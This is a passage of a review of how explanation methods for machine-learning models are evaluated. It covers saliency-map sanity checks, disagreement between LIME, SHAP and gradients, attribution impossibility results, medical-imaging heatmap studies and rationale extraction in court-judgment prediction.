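The result of a randomization test also depends on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), guided backpropagation passed the test on images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. So there is good reason to suspect a map that stays the same after complete randomization, at least on the task tested, but the amount of change is a poor measure of quality.

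### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen bankruptcy count toward a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

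The interviewees mostly cared about which features came top, in what order and with what sign, so the team defined agreement in those terms. The simplest measure is the share of the top k features that two explanations E₁ and E₂ have in common:

feature agreement = |top k of E₁ ∩ top k of E₂| / k.

Stricter versions also require the shared features to have the same rank, the same sign or both.

The team then compared six methods on COMPAS, German Credit, news articles and everyday photographs. On the news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and SHAP largely agreed about which regions mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of an image, had a correlation of 0.001 across pixels. Agreement was somewhat higher on COMPAS, partly because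 the team compared the top five of only seven features, and any two such lists share at least three.

Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. Suppose a loan model's score rises with income up to $80,000 and stays flat above that. For an applicant who earns $100,000, the gradient for income is zero, because a small raise would not change her score. SHAP gives income a large positive value, because her income raises her score relative to the average applicant's. Both values are faithful to the model, but a bank could mislead her by reporting either one without explaining what it measures.

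Few practitioners seem to choose between methods on such grounds. Krishna and colleagues showed about 25 researchers and data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or did not know how to choose.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. That would spare users some confusion, but methods that agree can still be wrong in the same way.

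### Choosing an explanation without a known answer

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) offers another way to choose between explanations. Its test, AXE, works on tables of data. It takes the features that an explanation ranks highest, finds the real cases most similar on those features alone, and predicts the model's output from its outputs for those cases. If the features drive the model, the prediction should be right. In one example, four methods gave conflicting explanations of why a model had classified a patient as diabetic. AXE scored SHAP 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the plain gradient 0.4.

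One test of AXE used deliberately deceptive models. LIME and SHAP both query a model on artificial cases, so a developer can build a model that discriminates by sex or race on real people but uses a harmless feature on artificial cases. The explanations then point to the harmless feature. In all ten such setups, which used German Credit, COMPAS and another crime dataset, AXE gave the better score to the explanation that revealed the discrimination. Two older scores alter features and measure how the output changes. The one that alters the important features failed in three of the ten setups, and the one that alters the unimportant features failed in seven. These scores also rely on artificial cases, so the same trick can distort them. Deletion scores might be vulnerable for the same reason.

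AXE has a different weakness. A feature can predict a model's output even if the model does not use it. If a lender's model uses only income, and wealth closely tracks income in the data, an explanation that wrongly names wealth will score almost as well as the correct one. AXE is therefore better at measuring whether an explanation would help someone predict the model's output than whether the explanation is faithful.

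### What an attribution cannot reveal

People often use attributions to answer what-if questions, such as whether a better credit score would help an applicant or whether a model is reacting to the watermark on an X-ray. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that for SHAP, Integrated Gradients and similar methods, answering these questions from the attribution alone may be no better than guessing.

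The theorem covers any method with two properties. Completeness means that the attributions φⱼ add up to the model's output for the case minus its average output over a set of comparison cases, called the baseline:

Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)].

Linearity means that if a model is a sum of functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

The theorem also makes two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary around its current value and that some of the baseline lies outside that neighborhood. The second is that the family of possible models includes some that behave in any chosen way near the case and follow straight-line pieces farther away. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption.

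Now suppose a user looks at the attribution and tries to decide between two kinds of behavior near the case, such as an output that rises with the feature and one that falls. Let sensitivity be the chance of correctly reporting "falls", and specificity the chance of correctly reporting "rises", each taken for the least favorable model. Then, however the user interprets the attribution,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

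Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

An example with one input shows why. Two lenders score applicants on income alone. Both give a certain applicant 0.5, and both give an average of 0.3 across all applicants. By completeness, the attribution to her income is 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2 at both. But near her income, one lender's score rises with income and the other's falls, and she cannot tell from the +0.2 which lender she is dealing with. The full proof extends this to many features by constructing, for any attribution value and any local behavior, a model that has both.

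This is a worst-case result, and the methods might do better on real trained networks. The team therefore tested networks on five tabular datasets (wine, credit, chess, bacteria and shellfish) and three common image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. The image result may matter less in practice, because each question was about a single pixel and users of heatmaps usually care about whole regions.

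Attributions can still answer what-if questions about linear models, and gradients can answer them for very small changes. For larger changes, the user can alter the input and run the model again. Suppose a model's output can change no faster than its input, and an auditor wants to know whether changing one feature by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. By the paper's formula, each random trial has at least a 40% chance of revealing such an effect, so five trials will find it at least 92% of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features tested together. Testing ten pixels of a watermark takes roughly 20,000 runs, which is still practical for many models.

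Inferences from Shapley values near zero call for caution. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that took such values to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the survival results. The rules may well have had no effect, but the values could not establish that.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) establishes another limit with a proof checked by the software Lean. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete. A complete ranking always puts one of two features ahead of the other. Suppose income and tax paid carry nearly the same information. One training run may produce a model that relies on income, and the next an equally accurate model that relies on tax. A faithful ranking would have to change between the two models, so it would not be stable. A bank that retrains its model every month could therefore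 give the same applicant a different main reason each time. It could avoid this by reporting the two features as tied.

### Planted shortcuts

Researchers can plant a shortcut in the training data so that they know what a correct explanation should show. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. In one version, they put a hospital tag on every hand X-ray in the pre-puberty group, so that a network estimating bone age could rely on the tag instead of the bones. Other versions used stripes or a blurred background. The team counted a network as faulty only if adding the planted signal to other images made the network switch to the matching class more than 85% of the time. These shortcuts are artificial, but researchers have found networks using real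 ones to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays.

The four attribution methods revealed the tag when the image contained it. On hand X-rays, the similarity between the heatmap and an ideal map showing only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. For the blurred background, it was only 0.13 to 0.21. But when the team gave tagged images to normal networks that did not use the tag, the similarity was still 0.46 to 0.61, so a heatmap that highlights the tag is weak evidence that the network relies on the tag.

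The team also tested TCAV, which measures how much a network's output depends on a concept the user defines with example images. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes, but only when someone thought to test for them. Tests of clinical concepts, such as the wrist bones, did not show that anything was wrong. A related method, which searches for concepts automatically, picked out the tag as a separate piece of the image in only 25% of examples.

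Then the team asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some had been told about possible planted signals and others had not. Besides SmoothGrad and TCAV, the study included influence functions, which show the training images that most affected an output. The median ratings were:

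| Explanation shown | Normal model, not warned | Faulty model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Faulty model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants who had not been warned became less enthusiastic about the faulty model when they saw an explanation, but they did not reject it. Only warned participants using TCAV rejected it. A one-point difference is also weak evidence, since warned participants with no explanation rated the faulty model a point higher than the normal one. The study used dog photographs, so it does not show how radiologists would do with the X-rays.

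*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a different measure and concludes, more optimistically, that some methods may reveal unknown shortcuts. The two papers can be reconciled. In Adebayo and colleagues' own results for untagged hand X-rays, the heatmaps of normal and faulty networks were only weakly similar for three of the four methods, so the shortcut did affect the heatmaps. But seeing that difference requires a normal copy of the network for comparison, which a hospital that buys one network doesn't have.

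Planted cues also work for text. For *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), researchers gave reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in those labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The model was over 97% accurate, which it could achieve only by using the articles. People often treat attention weights, which show how much a network draws on each word, as an explanation. Yet the articles received only 8.6% of the total attention weight, slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

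### Do better scores mean more useful explanations?

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) recruited 320 lay people to judge whether a classifier had labeled an image correctly. Everyone saw the image, the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three most similar training images. Two thirds of the labels were wrong, and half of those errors came from images the researchers had altered to fool the classifier.

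| Shown with the label and confidence | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the most eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the similar images helped most. On dog breeds, which lay people find hard to tell apart, nothing helped, and both the similar images and Extremal Perturbation made people perform significantly worse.

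The team then checked whether three common scores predicted how well people did with the heatmaps, and found poor correlations. All three scores measure how well a heatmap matches a box that a person has drawn around the object, so they test plausibility. The study did not test deletion or insertion scores, but it does offer a hint about them. Extremal Perturbation searches for the small set of pixels that keeps the classifier most confident, which is close to what insertion rewards, and its users did worst on dogs.

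### Why computed tests are still needed

Computed tests cost little to run, and a researcher can repeat them on thousands of cases whenever a model changes. They can also separate faults in the explanation from faults in the model. For example, a researcher who planted a shortcut knows what the heatmap should show. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that people cannot separate the two kinds of fault just by looking at a heatmap.

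People also tend to approve of explanations that match their expectations, which *AttributionLab* (2023) describes as confirmation bias. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, reports a survey with 148 responses in which people chose the best explanations of animal photographs. In several cases, their choices correlated strongly with the features they had said they expected, such as an elephant's trunk or a tiger's stripes. Such a user study can favor a simple, familiar explanation over a faithful one that includes the model's unusual behavior. Stefanowski is just as critical of computed scores, warning that a method can score well without being useful or correct.

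Nguyen and colleagues' experiment shows why researchers need both kinds of test. One of its three heatmaps highlighted the most eye-catching object in the picture and came from a separate program that did not use the classifier. On unaltered ImageNet photographs, people shown any of the three heatmaps were 6 to 8 percentage points more accurate than an automatic rule based on the classifier's confidence, while people shown only the label and confidence were 4 points more accurate. So the eye-catching heatmap was somewhat useful, perhaps because it drew attention to the right part of the picture, but it explained nothing about the classifier. The user study could not reveal that, but a randomization test would have, because changing the classifier's weights would not change the heatmap.

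## Tests of heatmaps on medical images

Researchers usually test a heatmap on a medical image by comparing it with a radiologist's outline of the disease. They use two main scores.

The first is overlap, also called intersection over union. The researcher keeps only the pixels above some cutoff, which turns the heatmap into a region H, and compares it with the radiologist's region R:

overlap = area of (H ∩ R) / area of (H ∪ R).

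The overlap score is 1 for identical regions and 0 for regions that share no pixels. If a nodule covers 100 pixels and the heatmap covers those plus 300 around them, the overlap is 100/400 = 0.25. The second score, the hit rate, is the share of images where the hottest pixel falls inside the outline. The nodule heatmap would count as a hit if its peak were on the nodule, so the hit rate penalizes blurry heatmaps less than the overlap score does.

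Both scores mainly measure plausibility, because the outline records where a radiologist sees disease, not what the network used. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, point out that a low score has three possible causes: the network relies on the wrong evidence and the heatmap correctly shows this, the network relies on the right evidence but the heatmap misplaces it, or both the network and the heatmap are wrong. For example, doctors treat a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) with a chest tube, and a network can learn to detect the tube. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, note that much of the tube may lie outside the outline. A faithful heatmap of that network would then score badly.

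### Chest X-rays, with radiologists as the yardstick

Saporta and colleagues tested seven heatmap methods on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital. The test set had 668 X-rays and covered ten findings, including devices such as tubes. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines. A separate group of three outlined the same X-rays so that the team could compare the heatmaps with expert performance. This matters because radiologists disagree about where a finding ends. The two groups agreed best on enlarged hearts, and even there the average overlap between their outlines was only 0.72.

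GradCAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but on average its overlap was 27% lower than that of the second group of radiologists, and its hit rate was 29% lower. The gap was widest for lung lesions, where its overlap was 76% lower and its hit rate was 66% lower. GradCAM had better overlap than the radiologists on two findings, atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid), but its hit rate was not significantly better on any finding.

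These figures cover only X-rays where the network correctly detected the finding, so wrong diagnoses do not explain the gap. Even for support devices, which the network detected almost perfectly, the heatmap's hottest pixel fell on the device only 36% of the time.

Heatmaps matched the outlines much better for large findings and much worse for elongated or irregular ones. When a finding appeared in several places, the heatmap often merged them into one blob, and the gap in hit rate between GradCAM and the radiologists grew. Saporta and colleagues suspect that low resolution is the cause. GradCAM produced a 14-by-14 grid, which they stretched over an image about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell covered roughly 140 pixels in each direction. Heatmaps are therefore least precise for small lesions, which doctors might most want help with.

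Heatmaps also matched the outlines somewhat better when the network was more confident (a rank correlation of 0.29 across all findings). The team suggests that heatmaps could therefore be safer to use for confident positive predictions. But this analysis included false positives, which have no outline for a heatmap to overlap, so part of the correlation probably arises because confident predictions are right more often.

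### Pneumothorax and pneumonia

Arun and colleagues tested eight methods on two public X-ray datasets, one with outlines of pneumothorax (10,675 images) and one with boxes around pneumonia (14,863 images). They had four criteria: how well a heatmap located the disease, whether it changed when they randomized the network's weights, whether two networks of the same design gave similar heatmaps, and whether networks of different designs did.

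To score location, they calculated precision (the share of highlighted pixels inside the outline) and recall (the share of the outline that the heatmap highlights) at every cutoff, and took the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect heatmap scores 1. They compared the heatmaps with a network trained on outlines to locate the disease, and with the average of all the outlines in the training and validation data, which is the same for every patient.

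| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| Best heatmap method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average outline | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Worst heatmap method (smoothed Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |

The average outline is the same for every patient, yet only one of the eight methods, XRAI, beat it on either dataset. XRAI scores whole regions instead of single pixels.

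XRAI was also one of two methods that failed the randomization test on both datasets. A method passed if the heatmaps from the original and the fully randomized network were less alike than heatmaps of two different X-rays. XRAI's heatmaps depended partly on the network's weights, since their location score fell when the weights were randomized. But these heatmaps, the most plausible in the study, kept much of their structure even after full randomization. With SmoothGrad, a randomized network even located pneumonia better than the trained one.

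To test repeatability, the team trained two networks of the same design from different random starting points and measured how similar their heatmaps were, on a scale where 1 means identical. SmoothGrad scored 0.18 on pneumothorax and 0.27 on pneumonia, while XRAI scored 0.64 and 0.84. A low score does not prove that the heatmaps are unfaithful, because two equally accurate networks can rely on different evidence.

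All eight methods failed at least one criterion. Arun and colleagues recommend locating disease with a network trained to do so. This is good advice for a doctor who wants to know the location, but such a network would not explain the classifier's diagnosis.

### Brain MRI and clinical requirements

Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022), in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, set two requirements for heatmaps based on what doctors need. A heatmap should be faithful to the model, and its plausibility should help a doctor tell right predictions from wrong ones. The task was to classify brain tumors called gliomas as lower-grade or high-grade from four types of MRI scan. The scans show different things, and doctors do not weigh them equally. One neurosurgeon reported spending 90% of the time on T1C, a scan taken with a contrast agent.

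The team therefore designed a score that checks both the place and the scan type:

score = Σₘ φₘ · sₘ / Σₘ φₘ.

Here sₘ is the share of the heat on scan type m that falls inside the tumor, and φₘ is how much the tumor on that scan type contributes to the network's accuracy. A heatmap scores well if it highlights the tumor on the scan types that matter most.

On real patients, the 16 methods' average scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.54. For 12 of them, scores differed significantly between correct and incorrect predictions, but the scores overlapped so much that a doctor could not tell from one heatmap whether the prediction was correct.

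To test faithfulness, the team generated artificial tumors whose shape on T1C always matched the correct grade, while the shape on another scan type, FLAIR, matched it only 70% of the time. When the two shapes conflicted, the network's prediction matched the T1C shape 99% of the time, so a faithful heatmap should highlight the tumor on T1C. Guided backpropagation scored highest, at 0.49, followed by guided GradCAM at 0.42. The other 14 methods all scored below 0.25. LIME, which did best of the 16 on a deletion test, scored 0.05 here, so two tests of faithfulness can rank the same methods very differently.

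Six neurosurgeons then rated how well the heatmaps matched their own judgment. They gave SmoothGrad the highest average, although it scored only 0.03 on the artificial tumors. Their agreement with each other was only 0.16, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Five of the six were still in training, and they saw heatmaps for only two cases, so the ranking means little. More worryingly, the doctors tended to assume the heatmaps were faithful, and accepted or rejected the model's suggestion according to how plausible the heatmap looked.

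### What failed to carry over from everyday photographs

Most of these methods were first developed and tested on everyday photographs. According to *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI*, a study with pathologists, GradCAM outperformed the alternatives available when it was new, both at locating objects and on faithfulness. It also outperformed most other methods on Saporta and colleagues' X-rays but came last on the brain scans. One reason is that the network merges the four scan types in its first layer. GradCAM uses a late layer, so it can only give one heatmap for all four, a problem that does not arise with a single photograph.

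Results of the randomization test did not carry over well to medical images either. The table compares the original test by Adebayo and colleagues, which used photographs, with the two medical studies.

| Method | Randomization, photographs | Randomization, chest X-rays | Artificial brain tumors (best possible is 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | Passed | Passed on both datasets | 0.02 |
| Guided backpropagation | Failed | Passed on both datasets | 0.49 |
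| Plain gradient | Passed | Failed on pneumothorax, passed on pneumonia | 0.19 |
| Integrated Gradients | Mixed | Failed on both datasets | 0.22 |

The pass mark may account for some of these reversals. Chest X-rays look much alike, so heatmaps of different patients may too, which would make Arun and colleagues' test easier to pass. Either way, a hospital should not choose a method just because it did well on photographs.

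Another problem with chest X-rays is that a heatmap can score well just by highlighting the place where a finding usually appears. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, measured this by drawing a box around each heatmap's main region and then moving the box without resizing it. For an enlarged heart, a box in a fixed position met the study's lenient standard every time. In a dataset with 984 radiologist-drawn boxes, GradCAM and a closely related method clearly beat the moved boxes on only two to four of the other seven findings. On Saporta and colleagues' X-rays, radiologists beat the moved boxes on four to seven of the seven or eight findings that Qiu counted, so the test can be passed. Researchers working with photographs had already found that a box in a fixed position is hard to beat, and that much of the apparent progress in locating objects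 disappeared under fairer tests.

*Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021) used eye tracking and found a similarity of 0.63 between one radiologist's gaze and the others', compared with 0.44 for the best GradCAM version. After a correction for where radiologists usually look on any chest X-ray, the similarity between radiologists fell to 0.03, so most of their original agreement came from a shared habit of looking at the same places.

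By contrast, *Diagnosis and detection of pneumonia using weak-label based on X-ray images* reports an average overlap of 0.82 between heatmaps and doctors' outlines of pneumonia. That is higher than the best agreement between Saporta and colleagues' two groups of radiologists, but it comes from only 20 images, and the study did not compare the heatmaps with a fixed outline.

### Better overlap with less faithfulness

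Qiu also built a new heatmap method, PACE, which multiplies an ordinary heatmap by a map of how unusual each part of the X-ray looks compared with the same part of 1,000 other X-rays. The second map does not depend on the classifier. PACE had better overlap than the two standard methods on the main dataset, so a developer choosing by overlap alone would have picked it. But when Qiu covered parts of the image and measured how the classifier's output changed, PACE was the least faithful of the three.

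The same separation appears in medical vision-language models, which take both images and text. Their attention weights are easy to display over the image as an explanation. Qiu cites a study that covered patches of the image and compared the effect on the model's output with the attention each patch received. On six of the seven tests, patches with more attention tended to have less effect on the output. The study used two ordinary image networks, explained with GradCAM, as positive controls, so the finding does not apply to every kind of heatmap.

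A multimodal language model can also be asked to point to a finding on an image. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) tests this on Saporta and colleagues' X-rays, comparing the models' hit rates on nine findings with those of GradCAM and radiologists. The hit rate is a fair measure of whether a model can locate a finding, but it cannot show that the model used that location to reach its diagnosis, because the model points in response to a separate question.

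### Can a heatmap warn of a wrong diagnosis?

Five of the six neurosurgeons in Jin and colleagues' study said they would check a heatmap when they doubted the AI's prediction. For this to help, heatmaps of wrong predictions have to look different from heatmaps of right ones.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this on 25,554 X-rays. They trained two networks on data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. For each finding a network reported, they measured how strongly the heatmap concentrated on the chest rather than the rest of the image. Between 47% and 66% of the reported findings were false alarms, so there were many errors to detect.

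Heatmap concentration hardly helped distinguish right findings from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.48 at NIH for the main network, while the network's confidence scored 0.65. Adding heatmap concentration to a confidence-based warning system, tuned at NIH, raised the score by at most about 0.01 at any site, and in Hanoi it made the warnings worse for this network. At NIH, for a given level of confidence, findings with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more likely to be wrong, whereas in Hanoi findings with concentrated heatmaps were more likely to be right.

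In Hanoi, 57% of this network's reported findings were false. Keeping only the more confident half lowered this to 42%, and keeping the half with the most concentrated heatmaps lowered it to 50%.

The mathematics of GradCAM helps to explain why. In this network, the heatmap before negative values are removed, M, adds up to the score for the finding:

Σ M(u,v) = HW · (z − b),

where z is the score, b is a constant, and H and W are the height and width of the heatmap grid. The heatmap therefore rearranges the evidence behind the score and is not a second opinion on it. A confident false alarm also has strong evidence behind it, and that evidence usually lies in the chest, as it does for a real finding.

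A heatmap's concentration on the chest is a crude measure. A radiologist might notice something subtler, but the study did not include radiologists as readers. A finer automatic check would be hard to build because it would need an outline of the lesion. A new patient's X-ray does not come with one, and a false alarm has no lesion to outline.

Studies that report high approval of heatmaps from doctors often leave out the images that the model misclassified. *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques* (Giavina-Bianchi, Vitor and colleagues, 2023) compared heatmaps of 100 melanomas with three signs that dermatologists look for: asymmetry, irregular borders and varied color. Two dermatologists, both authors of the paper, found total or partial agreement in 94% of assessments for GradCAM, 90% for LIME, and 85% to 88% for three relatives of GradCAM.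 The network had classified all 100 melanomas correctly. In tests, it wrongly flagged about one in five harmless lesions, but the dermatologists did not examine any of those heatmaps. The team had also cropped the images to the lesion before classification, which left little else for the heatmaps to highlight.

*PulmoX-Net*, a 2026 paper on chest X-rays, has the same gap. Clinicians rated its heatmaps an average of 4.4 out of 5 for plausibility, again on 100 correctly classified images. Researchers can also choose the method whose heatmaps look best. *Explainable Deep Learning for COVID-19 and Pneumonia Classification in Chest X-ray Images*, also from 2026, shows 15 heatmaps of one pneumonia X-ray. Some concentrate on the cloudy area in the lower lung, and others spread over normal anatomy and the background.

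### How heatmaps helped to expose shortcuts in COVID-19 models

*AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) is the best-known success for heatmaps in medicine. Early in the pandemic, many teams trained networks on X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and X-rays of other patients from another, so a network could score well by recognizing the source. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks the same way, and the heatmaps often highlighted the edges of the image and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side.

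The heatmaps were only one part of the investigation. The team also:

- tested the networks on X-rays from other hospitals, where they did much worse;
- trained a second kind of network to make COVID-19 X-rays look like negative ones and the reverse, which revealed systematic differences between the sources;
- edited the X-rays directly, for example by swapping the side markers between images, and checked whether the predictions changed.

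The edits provided stronger evidence than the heatmaps, because a prediction that changes with a marker is strong evidence that the network relies on it. The experiments with planted shortcuts showed that a heatmap highlighting a marker is only weak evidence of this. The investigators also had good reason to suspect the data and could look for patterns across many images, and the shortcuts had a definite place in the image. A heatmap would be less likely to reveal a shortcut such as overall contrast or blur.

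DeGrave and colleagues concluded that testing on outside data is not enough, because a shortcut may also work at the next hospital. Later researchers have accepted this conclusion without doing the extra checks it calls for. *"KAIZEN" method realizing implementation of deep-learning models for COVID-19 CT diagnosis* cites it but presents heatmaps of only a few example scans to verify its own models. The heatmaps highlight plausible signs of disease, but a few plausible examples cannot rule out a shortcut.

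### Should validation come before explanation?

*The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that a heatmap shows where the important pixels are but not what about them mattered. If it covers part of a lung, the network may have responded to fluid, to the edge of the heart or to something no doctor would recognize. The doctor has to guess, and will tend to assume that the network saw what a doctor would have seen. The heatmap then offers false reassurance about the patient. Ghassemi and colleagues prefer thorough testing of the model on varied patients and at several sites, and think explanations are better suited to developers and auditors.

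Supporters of explanations reply that a model can do well on tests for bad reasons. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, say that explanations let doctors check predictions against medical knowledge and detect a model's reliance on artifacts, and that without them a model may be "right for the wrong reason". The COVID-19 work supports this reply when an investigator can edit images and run the model again. It does not support it for a doctor with one patient and one heatmap, and Chapagai and colleagues' results count against it in that case. But they also found that heatmaps for the same finding varied between hospitals, so a sudden change across many patients' heatmaps could alert a hospital that something about its images is different, though it would not show whether the diagnoses have become less reliable.

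Their study also supports putting validation first. With the cutoff chosen at NIH, the main network detected 42% of cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) there but less than 1% at Stanford. It still ranked Stanford patients with edema above most of those without it, so the cutoff was the main problem. A test on a local sample with known diagnoses would reveal this, and the hospital could then choose a new cutoff without knowing which pixels the network used.

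## Tests of explanations of court judgments

COMPAS works from a set of factors about a defendant, but models for legal judgment prediction read a text describing the facts of a case, predict the outcome and mark passages as the rationale. Much of this research uses cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Applicants to the Court allege that a state violated particular articles of the European Convention on Human Rights, such as Article 3 (torture and inhuman treatment) or Article 6 (fair trial), and the Court rules on each allegation. Researchers hope that such models could help applicants choose which articles to invoke or judges find the relevant facts sooner. They generally say they do not want to replace judges.

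### From film reviews to judgments

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), the best-known benchmark for rationales, combines seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support an answer. The datasets include film reviews, questions about Wikipedia articles, and pairs of short sentences, but no court cases. Only the clinical trial reports needed professional annotators, who were doctors.

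ERASER has two scores for faithfulness, which are close relatives of the deletion and insertion scores for images. If p(text) is the model's probability for its original prediction, then

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the rationale),

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(rationale alone).

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the model's confidence in its prediction, and low sufficiency, because removing everything else barely lowers that confidence. Legal researchers still use these scores, for example in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026).

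Judgments are longer than most of the ERASER texts, but the main difference is that their outcomes are harder to trace to a particular passage. A reader can usually point to the sentence in a Wikipedia article that answers a question, whereas the facts of a case support an outcome only in combination with a legal rule and earlier decisions, which are often missing from the text given to the model.

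The facts also come from the court itself. At the European Court, staff draft them during the proceedings and finalize them only after the judges have decided. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (Santosh, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how this can reveal the outcome. The Court may stress the national authorities' failures when it finds a violation and their efforts when it finds none. A model can use this framing, but a lawyer who wants a forecast before the hearing has no such text.

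### Comparing models with lawyers

*Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues, 2021) introduced a dataset of 11,000 European Court cases. One legal expert marked the relevant paragraphs in 50 of them. The models predicted which articles the applicant claimed had been violated, which is easier than predicting the ruling.

To compare a model with the expert, the team took as many of the model's top-ranked paragraphs as the expert had marked in a case and calculated the share that the expert had also marked. The best model scored 53.6%, against 35.1% for paragraphs chosen at random. Its faithfulness scores were reasonable: removing its rationale lowered the probability of the correct articles by 0.20 on average, while keeping only the rationale lowered it by 0.04. So the model relied on the paragraphs it selected, although the expert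 had not marked almost half of its top choices. The expert noted that part of a full set of paragraphs can be enough to justify an allegation, so a low match does not always make a rationale unconvincing.

In *ILDC for CJPE*, Malik, Sanjay and colleagues (2021) did similar work on about 35,000 Indian Supreme Court cases, citing India's case backlog as a motive. Five legal experts (a law professor and his students) each predicted the outcome of 56 cases and marked the sentences that explained it. They were right 94% of the time on average, and their predictions agreed closely (0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The best model was right 78% of the time on a larger test set.

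Neither figure measures the ability to forecast decisions, because the team deleted the final section announcing the decision but left in the court's reasoning. Many of the models did best when they read only the last 512 tokens (words or parts of words).

The team explained the model's output by hiding one passage at a time and measuring how the output changed. Only about a third of the sentences marked by either the model or a given expert were marked by both. One overlap measure reached 0.83, but it divides by the smaller of the two selections, so a method that highlighted the entire judgment would score a perfect 1. The 56 cases remain in use, for instance in *Vichara* (2026), and *Falkor-IRAC* (2026) calls the full corpus the standard benchmark for Indian legal text.

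### A sentence that predicts the outcome but has no legal weight

An older dataset of European Court cases labels each case only by whether the Court found any violation. About 2,600 of its 7,000 training cases were inadmissible, for example because the applicant had missed a deadline. These cases are labeled "no violation", although the Court never considered whether a violation had occurred.

Almost all inadmissible cases open with a sentence like "The applicant, Ms K., is a Polish national and is represented by Mr N., a lawyer." In admissible cases, this information is in a separate section that the dataset leaves out. The word "represented" therefore predicts "no violation", although having a lawyer has no bearing on whether a violation occurred. When Santosh and colleagues inserted the word into the facts of cases where the Court had found a violation, trained networks changed their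 predictions.

Suppose a model gives a case a 0.90 probability of "no violation". The probability falls to 0.40 without the stock sentence and is 0.88 with that sentence alone. As a rationale, the sentence has a comprehensiveness of 0.50 and a sufficiency of 0.02, which are excellent scores. Like the hospital mark on an X-ray, it would correctly explain the model's prediction but give a lawyer no reason to drop the case.

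Santosh and colleagues removed four such cues:

- **Paragraph numbers.** These run lower in inadmissible cases because no earlier section precedes the facts. When the team deleted the numbers from the test cases, the original model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 81 to 51.
- **The length of the facts.** The Court needs fewer facts to dismiss a case as inadmissible.
- **The country accused.** Applicants bring some complaints mostly against a few governments.
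- **Distracting words such as "represented".** The team used simple decision trees to find words that predicted the outcome, and a legal expert picked out the irrelevant ones.

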